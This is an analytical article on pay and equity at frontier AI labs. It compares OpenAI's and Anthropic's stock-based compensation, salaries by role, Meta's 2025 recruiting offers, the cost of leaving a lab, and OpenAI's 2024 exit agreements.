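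A press figure can look better supported than it is when several outlets repeat it. Fore, The Decoder and Quartz all report that OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per employee, but they took the figure from the same article in *The Wall Street Journal*. Repetition can also change the details. Fore presents the average as what OpenAI paid in 2025, while The Decoder and Quartz make clear that it was a projection for investors.

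### How accounts measure equity

Stock-based compensation expense is the cost of staff equity that a company records in its accounts for a period. Under American accounting rules, the company normally values an award on the day it makes it and spreads that value over the time the employee has to work for it:

*yearly expense = number of units × value per unit on the grant date ÷ vesting years*

If a company grants an employee 20,000 units at $80 each, vesting over four years, it records an expense of $400,000 a year. That expense stays the same whether the share price halves or triples, although if it triples the employee receives shares worth $1.2 million a year. A company with a soaring share price therefore records much less than its staff receive, and the difference can last for years, until the old grants finish vesting.

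If units vest only once the company lists or is bought, the company normally records no expense for them until then. It then records the expense for all the work already done in a single quarter. An engineer two years into the grant above would add $800,000 to that quarter's expense. A company also reverses the expense for units that employees forfeit when they leave. Since OpenAI dropped its vesting cliff, people who leave after a few months keep some equity, and the expense for that equity stays in the total.

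### OpenAI's $1.5 million average

*The Wall Street Journal* compared OpenAI's average for 2025 with data from Equilar, a firm that tracks executive pay, on 18 large technology companies in the year before each one listed. OpenAI's average was about 34 times theirs after inflation, which implies a norm of about $44,000 per employee. The gap in stock-based compensation as a share of revenue was narrower, in the figures that The Decoder reproduces:

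| Company | Stock-based compensation as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2025 projection) | 46.2% |
| Palantir | 32.6% |
| Google | 14.6% |
| Facebook | 5.9% |
| Average of 18 companies | about 6% |

These figures are consistent. An average of $1.5 million across 4,000 people is $6 billion. If that is 46.2 per cent of revenue, revenue was about $13 billion, which is close to what OpenAI expected for the year.

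The comparison with Google is less certain than the others. The Decoder puts OpenAI's average at more than seven times Google's in 2003, which implies at most $214,000 at Google. Fore gives Google's average as about $250,000, a sixth of OpenAI's. The difference is small, and either way OpenAI paid far more equity per person than Google did before going public.

OpenAI was also a far more valuable company, which the comparison per employee doesn't allow for. Google had revenue of about $1.47 billion in 2003, so the 14.6 per cent that went to staff was roughly $214 million. That was 0.9 per cent of the $23 billion at which Google listed the next year. For OpenAI in 2025, the proportion was about 1.2 per cent. By this measure OpenAI was only a little more generous than Google, and it stands out because so few people share in so large a company.

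A typical employee may have earned much less in equity than the average expense of $1.5 million. If 400 of the 4,000 staff accounted for $10 million each, they would make up $4 billion of the total, and the other 3,600 would average about $556,000. The real split is unknown, but it is bound to be uneven at a company competing with offers as large as Meta's. The expense can also include awards to directors, consultants and people who left during the year, while the 4,000 figure covers only employees at one point in time. The expense excludes salaries and cash bonuses.

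The 2025 expense also doesn't measure what staff received. Much of it presumably came from grants that OpenAI made when its shares were cheaper, so the equity that vested that year was probably worth more than $6 billion. But a tender offer can raise the expense, because a company may have to record a cost if investors pay employees more than the shares' estimated fair value.

Some reports say OpenAI expects its stock-based compensation to be $3 billion a year until 2030, while The Decoder says it will rise by $3 billion a year. Only an increase makes sense, because the expense was already $4.4 billion in 2024 and about $6 billion in 2025, and a level of $3 billion would mean halving it while competing to hire. Quartz also describes the costs as rising for years. Five increases of $3 billion would take the annual expense from $6 billion to about $21 billion in 2030. That would be more than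 $5 million per employee if OpenAI still had 4,000 employees, but $1.5 million with 14,000, the same as in 2025, so the projection could reflect hiring as easily as rising pay.

### Anthropic's stock expense

Anthropic recorded $1.07 billion of stock-based compensation in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), which draws on the company's filing with the securities regulator. For 5,300 employees, this comes to about $202,000 each for the quarter, or a little over $800,000 a year. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the quarter, so stock-based compensation equalled 6.3 per cent of revenue.

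On these figures, Anthropic looks much stingier than OpenAI. Its expense was half as large per person and about a seventh as large as a share of revenue. The gap in the share of revenue is mainly due to Anthropic's higher sales. Anthropic took in more in that quarter than OpenAI did in all of 2025. If OpenAI had sold at the same rate, its $6 billion expense would have been about 9 per cent of revenue.

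The contrast per person is also doubtful because, at the end of September, Anthropic had yet to record $32.3 billion in expenses for restricted stock units it had already granted. Spread over four years, that is about $8.1 billion a year, or $1.5 million for each current employee, almost exactly OpenAI's average. A shorter period would raise the annual figure, and any new grants would add to it. If some of the units depended on a stock market listing as well as on time worked, the company's fourth-quarter accounts will show a jump in this expense.

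The same figure shows roughly how far accounts can lag behind the market. Dividing $32.3 billion by the 1.03 billion units that staff had yet to earn at the listing gives about $31 a unit, while a share sold for $83. The $31 is only a rough guide to the units' average value when granted, because the dates differ by seven weeks and the company may already have recorded part of the units' cost. Even so, if the share price stays near the offer price, Anthropic's accounts will probably show well under half of what its staff receive.

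Anthropic's preferred measure of profit excludes staff equity. Its operating margin in the third quarter was minus 3 per cent under standard accounting rules and 15 per cent on an adjusted basis. The adjusted figure leaves out the $1.07 billion of stock-based compensation and $1.96 billion of non-cash charitable contributions. Together these equal nearly 18 per cent of revenue, which accounts for the gap between the two margins. Issuing shares dilutes shareholders, though companies defend such adjustments on the ground that it uses no cash. The unadjusted accounts are therefore the better source for the cost of Anthropic's staff.

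### What Anthropic's staff held at the listing

Unlike OpenAI's $1.5 million, the average of $44 million per Anthropic employee that many newspapers reported in November is the market value of all outstanding awards on one day, divided by the number of employees. Cameron uses an earlier version of the prospectus, with about 1.8 billion options at an average strike price of $2.91 and 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, the options were worth about $144 billion after subtracting the strike price, and the other awards were worth about $91 billion. EconoTimes uses the final prospectus, which has slightly fewer of both.

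| Award count | Strike price subtracted? | Total value | Per employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier filing | no | $241 billion | $45.4 million |
| Earlier filing | yes | $235 billion | $44.4 million |
| Final prospectus | no | $232 billion | $43.9 million |
| Final prospectus | yes | $227 billion | $42.9 million |

The last row is the best estimate, though the choice of row matters little compared with the other problems with the average. The awards cover about 2.8 billion shares, two and a half times the 1.127 billion that Anthropic sold in the offering, including all the extra shares its banks were allowed to buy.

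Anthropic was founded in 2021, and most of the $227 billion comes from the rise in its share price since it made the awards. None of it is yearly pay. An employee who received options on $500,000 worth of shares, at a strike price of $2.91, would have had about 172,000 options, worth $13.8 million at the offer price. A recruiter using the usual formula for total compensation would have counted that grant as $125,000 a year.

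*Anthropic's IPO* (Fore, 2026) describes employees as holding $232 billion in combined wealth, but much of that is not yet wealth, because the figure counts unearned restricted stock units and perhaps some unvested options. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35 per cent after the results for 2026.

The total probably includes awards held by former employees who aren't in the headcount. Options that an employee has earned but not exercised can remain outstanding after they leave, and Cameron writes of "current and former employees" becoming millionaires on paper. If former staff hold a tenth of the awards, the average for current staff falls to about $39 million.

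The $232 billion total probably leaves out the founders' main holdings, because it excludes shares owned outright and founders usually own most of their shares that way. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires*, Fore puts the seven founders' holdings at about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion together, of which they sold nearly $2 billion. If the total had included that $139 billion, everyone else would have shared $93 billion, which is barely enough for the number of very rich employees in other estimates. Some founders may also hold options, but these would change the average much less than their shares would.

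### The mean and the median

Cameron cites Hill.com estimates that up to 2,800 Anthropic employees have more than $10 million in equity and 600 have more than $100 million. Firoz (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*, adds that about 5,100 have more than $1 million. These numbers come from a model because the prospectus gives no breakdown by employee.

If the model is right, the median is far below the mean. The median employee of 5,300 ranks about 2,650th, just inside the 2,800 who hold more than $10 million, and has perhaps $11 million, a quarter of the mean. Since 2,800 is an upper estimate and may include people who have left, the true median could well be below $10 million.

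If the 2,200 people with between $10 million and $100 million average $30 million, and the 2,300 with between $1 million and $10 million average $4 million, together they would hold about $75 billion of the $232 billion. That would leave $157 billion for the top 600, or about $260 million each, so 11 per cent of the staff would own two-thirds of the equity. The two averages are guesses, but any plausible choice leaves most of the money with a minority who joined early.

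The median is a better guide than the average to who can afford to resign, because a mass departure would take hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom are not early employees. An employee with the median $11 million, all of it vested, could have sold at most $1.1 million of it on the first day, before tax. That would cover several years of living costs in San Francisco, but it is far less than the average of $44 million suggests.

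Reports also give different counts of people with more than $100 million. Fore, citing CNBC, gives "at least 400", and Cameron gives 600. Faisal gives both, crediting 400 to CNBC and 600 to an essay in *The New York Times*. Both figures can be right, because 400 is a minimum and 600 is an estimate. The share price may explain part of the difference, since a holder needed about 1.2 million shares to reach $100 million at the offer price and only 900,000 at the opening price of $111.50. It is unlikely to explain all of it. The shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price, but raising the count from 400 to 600 would take a rise of more than 80 per cent if the number of holders falls between $10 million and $100 million at the rate the model implies. Some of the 600 may be former employees. The reports suggest that at least 400 people, and perhaps 600, had more than $100 million on paper.

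## Comparing pay across specialised roles

Much of the difference in wealth among Anthropic's staff comes from when they joined. Labs also pay some jobs more than others, but the salaries they advertise for most technical roles overlap.

### What each role involves

A research scientist devises new ways to train models and tests whether they work, as in OpenAI's *Research Scientist, PhD* role. A research engineer builds and runs the training. At Anthropic, for example, research engineers handle "post-training", the later stages of training that make a model useful and safe for customers, and may have to deal with failures at weekends.

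An infrastructure engineer keeps a lab's computers working together. At Anthropic, this includes sending each user's request to a suitable machine. A chip-performance engineer rewrites low-level software so that the same chips do more work. Anthropic's *Performance Engineer, GPU* (2025) covers work from the arithmetic on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the main type of AI chip, to the coordination of thousands of them.

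Safety researchers study how to make models behave as intended and how to detect when they don't. Some specialise in interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the calculations inside a trained model, as in Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* role. Security engineers protect the lab's devices, accounts and data from intruders. Product engineers build the software that customers use.

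These titles overlap. Everyone on Anthropic's interpretability team writes code and runs experiments, and OpenAI sometimes advertises a single job as "research scientist / research engineer".

### Salaries and equity by role

OpenAI advertises $250,000 to $445,000 for a research scientist. Its other ranges below come from its advertisements *Research Engineer, AI for Science* (2026), *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) and *Software Engineer, Core Science* (2026). The Anthropic column draws on the GPU and interpretability jobs, *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026), *Applied AI, Research Engineer* (2026) and an undated advertisement for a job training reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The Applied AI job involves working with customers. The Meta salaries are from Fortune (2025). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

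| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research scientist | $250,000–$445,000 | – | $305,000–$581,000 |
| Research engineer | $310,000–$460,000 | $350,000–$500,000 | up to $440,000 |
| Chip-performance engineer | – | $280,000–$850,000 | – |
| Safety or interpretability researcher | $250,000–$445,000 | $350,000–$850,000 | – |
| Security engineer | – | $320,000–$405,000 | – |
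| Product engineer | $293,000–$385,000 | $300,000–$400,000 | up to $480,000 |
| *Yearly equity, average for all staff* | *about $1.5 million* | *about $800,000* | *about $225,000* |

The last row divides each company's stock expense by its headcount, using OpenAI's projection for 2025, Anthropic's figures for the third quarter of 2026 and Meta's accounts for 2024. Meta's average is low because most of its roughly 74,000 employees did not work on frontier models. Advertisements and self-reports are not detailed enough to show equity by role.

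Salary ranges start at similar levels and differ mainly at the top. Anthropic's chip-performance and interpretability jobs can pay more than twice as much as its security job, though the chip job's lowest salary is below the security job's. Research engineers don't appear to earn less than research scientists. OpenAI's salary range is higher for engineers than for scientists, and the company has offered $380,000 to $500,000 for a post-training job open to both.

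The bottom of an advertised salary range may be lower than what anyone receives. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026) offered a flat $295,000 to people starting their careers, $45,000 more than the lowest advertised salary for a research scientist. Salaries can also exceed the top of the range. Anthropic's visa filings include two technical staff with base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires* (2026), which summarises a *Business Insider* report. Those two may be senior managers rather than researchers.

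Staff costs are a rough check on these salaries. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the average cost at $107,000 per worker per month. If the bill is for the third quarter and includes the $1.07 billion of stock-based compensation, the remaining $630 million comes to about $475,000 a year per employee. That includes benefits and payroll taxes, so the average salary is probably well within the advertised ranges.

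For new researchers, equity seems to make up most of their pay. In Rora's figures, PhD graduates at OpenAI received $865,000 in total. If their salary was about $295,000, like that of early-career recruits in 2026, two-thirds of the total came from equity and bonuses.

### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison starts with level, meaning an employee's rank within their job. Anthropic's corporate security job is senior and pays up to $405,000. Anthropic has advertised $405,000 to $485,000 for a "staff" security engineer, which is one rank higher at most technology companies. The top of the staff range is 26 per cent above the top of the range for OpenAI's product job, while the top of the senior range is only 5 per cent above it. Labs name their levels differently, so years of experience and the size of the projects a person leads are better guides than the label.

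Similar titles can also cover different occupations. OpenAI has advertised for a "People Research Scientist" at $170,000 to $220,000. The title suggests that the job is to study employees rather than models. Including it would make research scientists look worse paid than they are.

Location affects pay less within the United States than between countries. Anthropic gives a single range for its corporate security job in San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Washington, DC, although taxes and rents differ between those cities. Jobs in London usually have their own, lower ranges.

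The offers should match in level and location, date from the same few months, and include the same type of equity. Grants should then be compared by their value when granted, per year of vesting, using a similar kind of share price for both labs. Current values would also reflect changes in each lab's share price since the grant.

The joining date can affect pay more than any other factor. Suppose two engineers at the same level join Anthropic a year apart, each with a salary of $320,000 and $1.6 million of RSUs that vest monthly over four years. The first joins in August 2025, when Anthropic was close to raising money at a $170 billion valuation (Shibu, 2025, *'We Don't Negotiate'*). The second joins in August 2026, after the valuation had reached $965 billion. Suppose also that new shares dilute the first engineer's stake by 25 per cent before the listing and the second's by 10 per cent.

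| | Joined August 2025 | Joined August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant value on joining | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Company valuation on joining | $170 billion | $965 billion |
| Value of the whole grant at the $1.5 trillion listing | $10.6 million | $2.2 million |
| Part already earned at the listing | $3.3 million | $0.1 million |

Both engineers accepted an offer of $720,000 a year. At the listing price, the first engineer's pay is about $3 million a year and the second's about $880,000, for the same work. The gap would be wider if the second engineer had received options on $1.6 million worth of shares rather than the shares themselves, because the payoff at the listing would be about $640,000 instead of $2.2 million.

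Grant values are the right basis for judging whether a lab pays one role more than another. Current values are better for judging who could afford to resign, and the first engineer's is far higher even though the lab treated them equally.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta's offers to individual researchers far exceeded ordinary pay for any of these roles. Mark Zuckerberg was recruiting for a new division to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses human ability) and often approached candidates himself.

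Sam Altman's claim about $100 million signing bonuses, which Meta disputed, is the least reliable part of this account. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff, "Look, you guys, the market's hot. It's not that hot," according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*.

Siegler's *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer* quotes a *WIRED* report that Meta made at least ten offers to OpenAI staff of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. The remaining three years would therefore average less than $67 million each. Meta was apparently willing to pay heavily in the first year, which compensates recruits for unvested shares they give up elsewhere but leaves them less reason to stay.

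A researcher who had worked at Apple was reportedly offered more than $200 million, according to Shibu. By comparison, the median chief executive in the S&P index of large American companies received $17.1 million in 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Very little of the money in the largest packages was ready cash. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025) notes that even Zuckerberg was not paying a billion dollars in cash when it discusses the reported offer to Andrew Tulloch.

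Soon after Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, Sternlicht (2025) reported in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* that some researchers had moved. Lucas Beyer joined Meta with two colleagues, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, according to The Decoder. Sohail reports in *Anthropic Co-Founder Says Meta Attempted The Same Multi-Million-Dollar Tactic* that 40 per cent of the 44 people on a list of the superintelligence division's staff, or about 18, had worked at OpenAI. Nobody has published the terms most of them agreed to.

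Bosworth said OpenAI's Altman was countering Meta's offers, and in August 2025 OpenAI gave its research and engineering teams one-time bonuses, worth several million dollars each in some cases, according to CTech's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity*. *The Verge* reported that about 1,000 people would receive them in quarterly instalments over two years. The instalments give staff a reason to stay, since someone due $2 million in eight equal parts would forfeit $1.5 million by leaving after six months.

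### Pay by level or by negotiation

Anthropic refused to join the bidding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that it would not compromise its pay principles when individuals received outside offers. Anthropic assigns each recruit to one of many levels, which determines their pay. "We don't negotiate that level because we think it's unfair," Amodei said on a podcast that Shibu quotes.

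Amodei argued that a rival's offer is weak evidence of how good someone is. In his view, an employee whom Zuckerberg happens to pick doesn't deserve ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. Matching offers can also be expensive. Suppose ten engineers each earn $700,000 and one gets an offer of $7 million. Matching it costs an extra $6.3 million a year, or $63 million if the other nine demand and get the same raise. Fixed pay levels also spare staff from interviewing elsewhere just to get a raise, and protect people who negotiate badly.

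Negotiated pay has advantages when a few people are much more productive than their colleagues. If losing one researcher would delay a model by three months, a lab may gain by paying that person far more than the usual rate, which a rule against exceptions would prevent. Levels can't capture every difference in skill, and people who can't negotiate their pay have more reason to contest their level. Built In lists opaque levels and the timing of promotions as possible reasons for staff to feel underpaid.

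Anthropic's seven co-founders each have the same number of options and RSUs, and their total stakes differ by only a few per cent, according to *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, told Gerut this was unusual. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, each earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025, less than the highest salary Anthropic now advertises for a GPU engineer. Their salaries rose to $1.4 million in July 2026.

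The data on retention favour Anthropic, but they don't show that fixed levels are the reason. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, compared how many engineers each company hired for every one it lost in 2025, as OODA Loop reports:

| Company | Engineers hired for each one lost |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.18 |
| Meta | 2.07 |
| Google | 1.17 |

This ratio depends as much on hiring as on retention. A company with 1,000 engineers that loses 100 and hires 268 has a ratio of 2.68. If it hires 117 instead, the ratio falls to 1.17, though its staff are no more likely to leave. SignalFire cautioned against expecting Meta and Google to grow as fast as younger firms.

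According to SignalFire's 2025 talent report, Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its recruits for at least two years, Google DeepMind 78 per cent, OpenAI 67 per cent and Meta 64 per cent. DeepMind almost equalled Anthropic without making the same public commitment to fixed pay, so other factors must also affect retention.

Amodei and Benjamin Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, credited the company's mission for staff staying. Amodei said some staff would not even talk to Zuckerberg. Mann said the choice to stay was not hard, according to Bazmi in *Anthropic cofounder claims Meta’s 'pretty cheap' $100M offers did not tempt*. Both had an interest in saying so, and staff who stayed also gained financially, since a grant from August 2025 was worth more than six times as much at the listing, after the dilution in the example above. No one knew that at the time, but anyone who expected the valuation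 to keep rising had a financial reason to turn Meta down. Anthropic did lose at least one engineer, Joel Pobar, to Meta.

### Hiring a whole team

Hiring researchers one at a time is slow and can fail if each waits to see what the others do. A larger company can instead get a working team from a startup without buying it, by paying to license its technology and hiring its founders and best researchers at the same time. The startup still exists, and its investors get their money back from the licence fee.

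Microsoft used this structure in March 2024, when it agreed to pay the AI startup Inflection a reported $650 million and hired most of its staff. Google used it that August with the chatbot company Character.AI, reportedly paying $2.7 billion. The deal brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left Google to found the startup and is a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. In July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding software company Windsurf and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers.

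These deals are quicker than acquisitions partly because they may avoid a merger review. But Britain's competition authority decided that it could treat Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team as a merger, and then cleared the deal.

Ordinary employees can lose out in licence deals. In a normal acquisition, the buyer pays for everyone's shares and usually takes over or replaces the unvested ones. In a licence deal, employees the buyer doesn't hire keep shares in a company that has lost its leaders, and the startup's directors decide how much of the fee reaches them. Many Windsurf employees expected to get little or nothing until Cognition, another AI startup, bought what remained of the company and agreed to give all the remaining employees a share of the proceeds.

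Meta achieved a similar result by buying a minority stake. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, Entrepreneur reports. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion. Meta also agreed to acquire NFDG, the venture capital firm of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, before hiring both, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Friedman joined Wang in running the new division, Fortune (2025) reports. It is impossible to say how much of the $14.3 billion paid for Wang and the team, because Meta also received a stake that it could hold or sell.

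### What happened to the recruits in 2026

Several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Google also lost Shazeer, who left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after Google bought his team in the Character.AI deal. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left Google for Anthropic the same month.

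Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, shows how hard it is for a young company to keep its team. Its researchers turned down Meta's first approaches in 2025, but Tulloch joined Meta later that year, and more staff left for OpenAI in January 2026. That summer Lilian Weng also joined OpenAI, becoming the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries*.

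Low salaries don't explain those departures. Thinking Machines has advertised $350,000 to $475,000 for software engineers, more than OpenAI's range for a product engineer. Fortune (2026) suggests that startups can't afford many of the high six- and seven-figure cash packages that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer, and that researchers may see a startup's options as riskier than shares in an established company. Startup options can still gain more than those shares, but only if the company survives long enough.

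Very large offers continued into 2026. In April, Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (2026) reported that some deals for top researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars or more. By August, Axios was reporting that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public, which for a time gave both companies an advantage over Meta and Google without outbidding them.

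That advantage made Amodei worry that people were joining for the money. Anthropic began asking job candidates a blunt question about money, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. The Next Web cites the engineer Gergely Orosz, who found the worry strange in a company that reportedly pays more than any other lab. Candidates can guess which answer the interviewer wants, so the question probably deters few people who care mainly about pay.

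Since its listing, Anthropic can no longer offer new staff shares at a pre-listing price, while OpenAI still can. In December 2026, Fore reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Amodei wants recruits to tell the rivals they reject why they chose Anthropic. Amodei thinks hearing this often enough wears the other company down. It may also put pressure on rivals to change something other than pay.

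### Why some roles earn more

Scarcity explains part of the difference. People learn to run the largest training projects mainly by working on them, and few companies can afford such projects. The Next Web describes the same few hundred people moving among the leading labs. Security and product engineers can learn most of what they need at banks, software companies or government agencies, so labs have many more candidates for those roles.

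A researcher's value depends on more than scarcity, because their decisions also determine how well a lab uses very expensive computers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. That is about $150 million for each of its 5,300 employees, compared with a yearly staff cost of about $1.3 million each.

Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year on computing and an engineer finds a way to do the same work with 2 per cent fewer chips, saving $400 million a year. Someone else would probably have found the improvement eventually, so the engineer's contribution is only the saving made before then. If a colleague would have found it three months later, that contribution is worth $100 million. That is why Mann could call a $100 million offer "pretty cheap" even while saying it failed to tempt Anthropic's staff.

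A lab would rationally pay a person at most what their work is worth to it, and competing bids determine how much of that value the person receives. If an engineer is worth $100 million to one lab and $60 million to another, the first may have to offer a little over $60 million. If the engineer's only alternative is a software company offering $1 million, slightly more than $1 million could be enough. Meta's entry into the bidding therefore raised offers within weeks, even though the researchers were no more skilled than before.

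Together, these causes explain the salary table fairly well. Chip-performance engineers directly affect computing costs, and few people can do their work. A good security engineer may prevent an equally large loss, such as the theft of a model, but it is hard to measure an attack that never happened or tell which engineer stopped it. Product engineers can raise revenue, but their skills are more common. The causes explain equity less well because its value depends so much on when someone joined.

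### Whether safety roles pay less

Advertised salaries are not generally lower for safety work. OpenAI lists the same range, $250,000 to $445,000, for a researcher who works on overseeing models and for a research scientist. Anthropic's range for interpretability work has the same maximum as its range for GPU work and a minimum $70,000 higher. The minimum for OpenAI's post-training job is $130,000 higher than for its safety job, but the post-training job also pays more than the general research scientist job, so the difference probably reflects seniority or demand for that speciality.

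OpenAI included safety staff in its August 2025 bonuses, along with staff in applied engineering and scaling, according to *The Verge*.

Safety researchers could still be paid less in equity, which the labs don't publish by role. Anthropic's rule of paying by level should prevent this if the company promotes safety researchers as readily as others. At labs that negotiate pay, safety researchers may get smaller grants if rivals bid less for them. The best-known recipients of Meta's largest offers built or trained models, and none was known mainly for safety work.

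Safety researchers also have worse-paid alternatives outside the labs. The British government's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public employers in the field, has advertised research jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, without shares. A safety researcher who leaves the frontier labs may have to accept a fraction of their previous pay to stay in the field, while a chip-performance engineer could move to a chipmaker or cloud company and still receive shares.

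## What it costs to leave

A safety researcher who leaves a frontier lab for a government institute gives up more than the difference in salary. They lose their unvested shares and may have trouble selling the vested ones. Some contracts also make a leaver wait months before joining a competitor. A new employer can make up some or all of these losses, so the cost of leaving is roughly:

*unvested equity lost + expected loss on vested equity + salary lost while barred from working − what the new employer replaces*

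Unvested equity is pay for work the employee has not done yet, and the next job will also pay for that time. It therefore makes most sense to calculate the cost of leaving over the time left until the old grant fully vests.

### An invented engineer's choice

Suppose an engineer at a private lab has a salary of $320,000 and 20,000 RSUs, granted at $80 each and vesting over four years. After two years, the share price has tripled to $240. The engineer has 10,000 vested shares, plus 10,000 unvested units worth $2.4 million. The lab excludes former staff from its tender offers, so the engineer would value the vested shares 15 per cent lower on leaving. The contract also bars the engineer from working for a competitor for three months after leaving, without pay.

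At first, the engineer's best alternative is a job with the same salary and no shares. Then a rival lab offers the same salary, a $500,000 signing bonus and a $4 million grant that vests over four years. Only $1.75 million of that grant would vest in the 21 months between the end of the wait and the date the old grant would have finished vesting.

| Over the next two years | Before the rival's offer | After it |
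| --- | --- | --- |
| Unvested equity lost | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Lower value of vested shares | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Three months without salary | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Replaced by the new employer | $0 | −$2,250,000 |
| Cost of leaving | $2,840,000 | $590,000 |

The rival's offer has a headline value of $4.5 million, nearly twice the unvested equity, but the engineer still loses money over the two years. After the old grant runs out, the new one still pays $1 million a year, so a patient engineer might accept anyway, unless the old lab gives generous top-up grants.

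The result depends heavily on the old lab's share price. If it had stayed at $80, leaving would have cost $1 million before counting the rival's offer, and the same offer would have left the engineer $1.25 million better off.

Stock options can add another cost. Many companies give departing staff 90 days to exercise their vested options. Someone leaving with 100,000 ordinary options at Anthropic's average strike price of $2.91 would pay $291,000 to exercise them. With shares at $83, they would also owe about $3 million in federal tax on the gain, perhaps while a lock-up still prevents them from selling the shares. Some companies remove this problem by giving former staff several years to exercise.

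### Vesting from the first day

Carta's Walker says that under the usual schedule, the first 25 per cent of a grant vests after a year. An employer that dismisses a recruit with a $1.6 million grant just before that date avoids handing over $400,000 in shares.

In April 2025, OpenAI shortened the wait before new employees' equity starts to vest from twelve months to six, and that December it told staff it was ending the wait, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change in the summer. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, presented the change as a way to encourage new staff to take risks without fearing "being let go before accessing their first chunk of equity", as *The Wall Street Journal* put it (quoted in Nusca, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, 2025).

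Removing the vesting cliff makes joining easier because a recruit who has just forfeited shares elsewhere no longer risks ending up with none. It also makes leaving easier, but only in the first months. With monthly vesting, someone who quits after five months keeps $167,000 of a $1.6 million grant instead of nothing, but still gives up the other $1.43 million.

Anthropic still made staff wait six months for their first equity to vest in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the dangers of AI after four months at the company. Coxon told Mills that none of his equity had vested and that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. Under OpenAI's rule he would have kept a twelfth of a four-year grant. Forfeiting his Anthropic equity made his warning more credible, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival.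 Mills adds that researchers who resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years, and so presumably left with vested stock.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees normally keep their vested equity when they leave, whatever they do next. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had reserved the power to take it back.

On 17 May, just after chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and senior safety researcher Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, Kelsey Piper of *Vox* reported that the company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, "likely worth millions of dollars" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

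Under OpenAI's exit terms, leavers who would not promise silence risked losing pay they had already earned, whereas companies often pay extra for such a promise. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, later said he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. In two cases that *Vox* examined, the leaver had seven days to decide whether to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from his AI governance job at OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign because he wanted to be free to criticise the company. He said the equity at stake made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and *The New York Times* valued it at about $1.7 million. In the calculation above, refusing added that amount to the possible cost of leaving, on top of any equity that had not yet vested.

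Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said he was "genuinely embarrassed". He also said he had not known about the provision, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*.

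Piper then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers over staff equity and carried Altman's signature. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, since executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse. His other claim, that OpenAI never cancelled any vested units, has held up. It means less than it seems to, because most leavers signed, and a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out.

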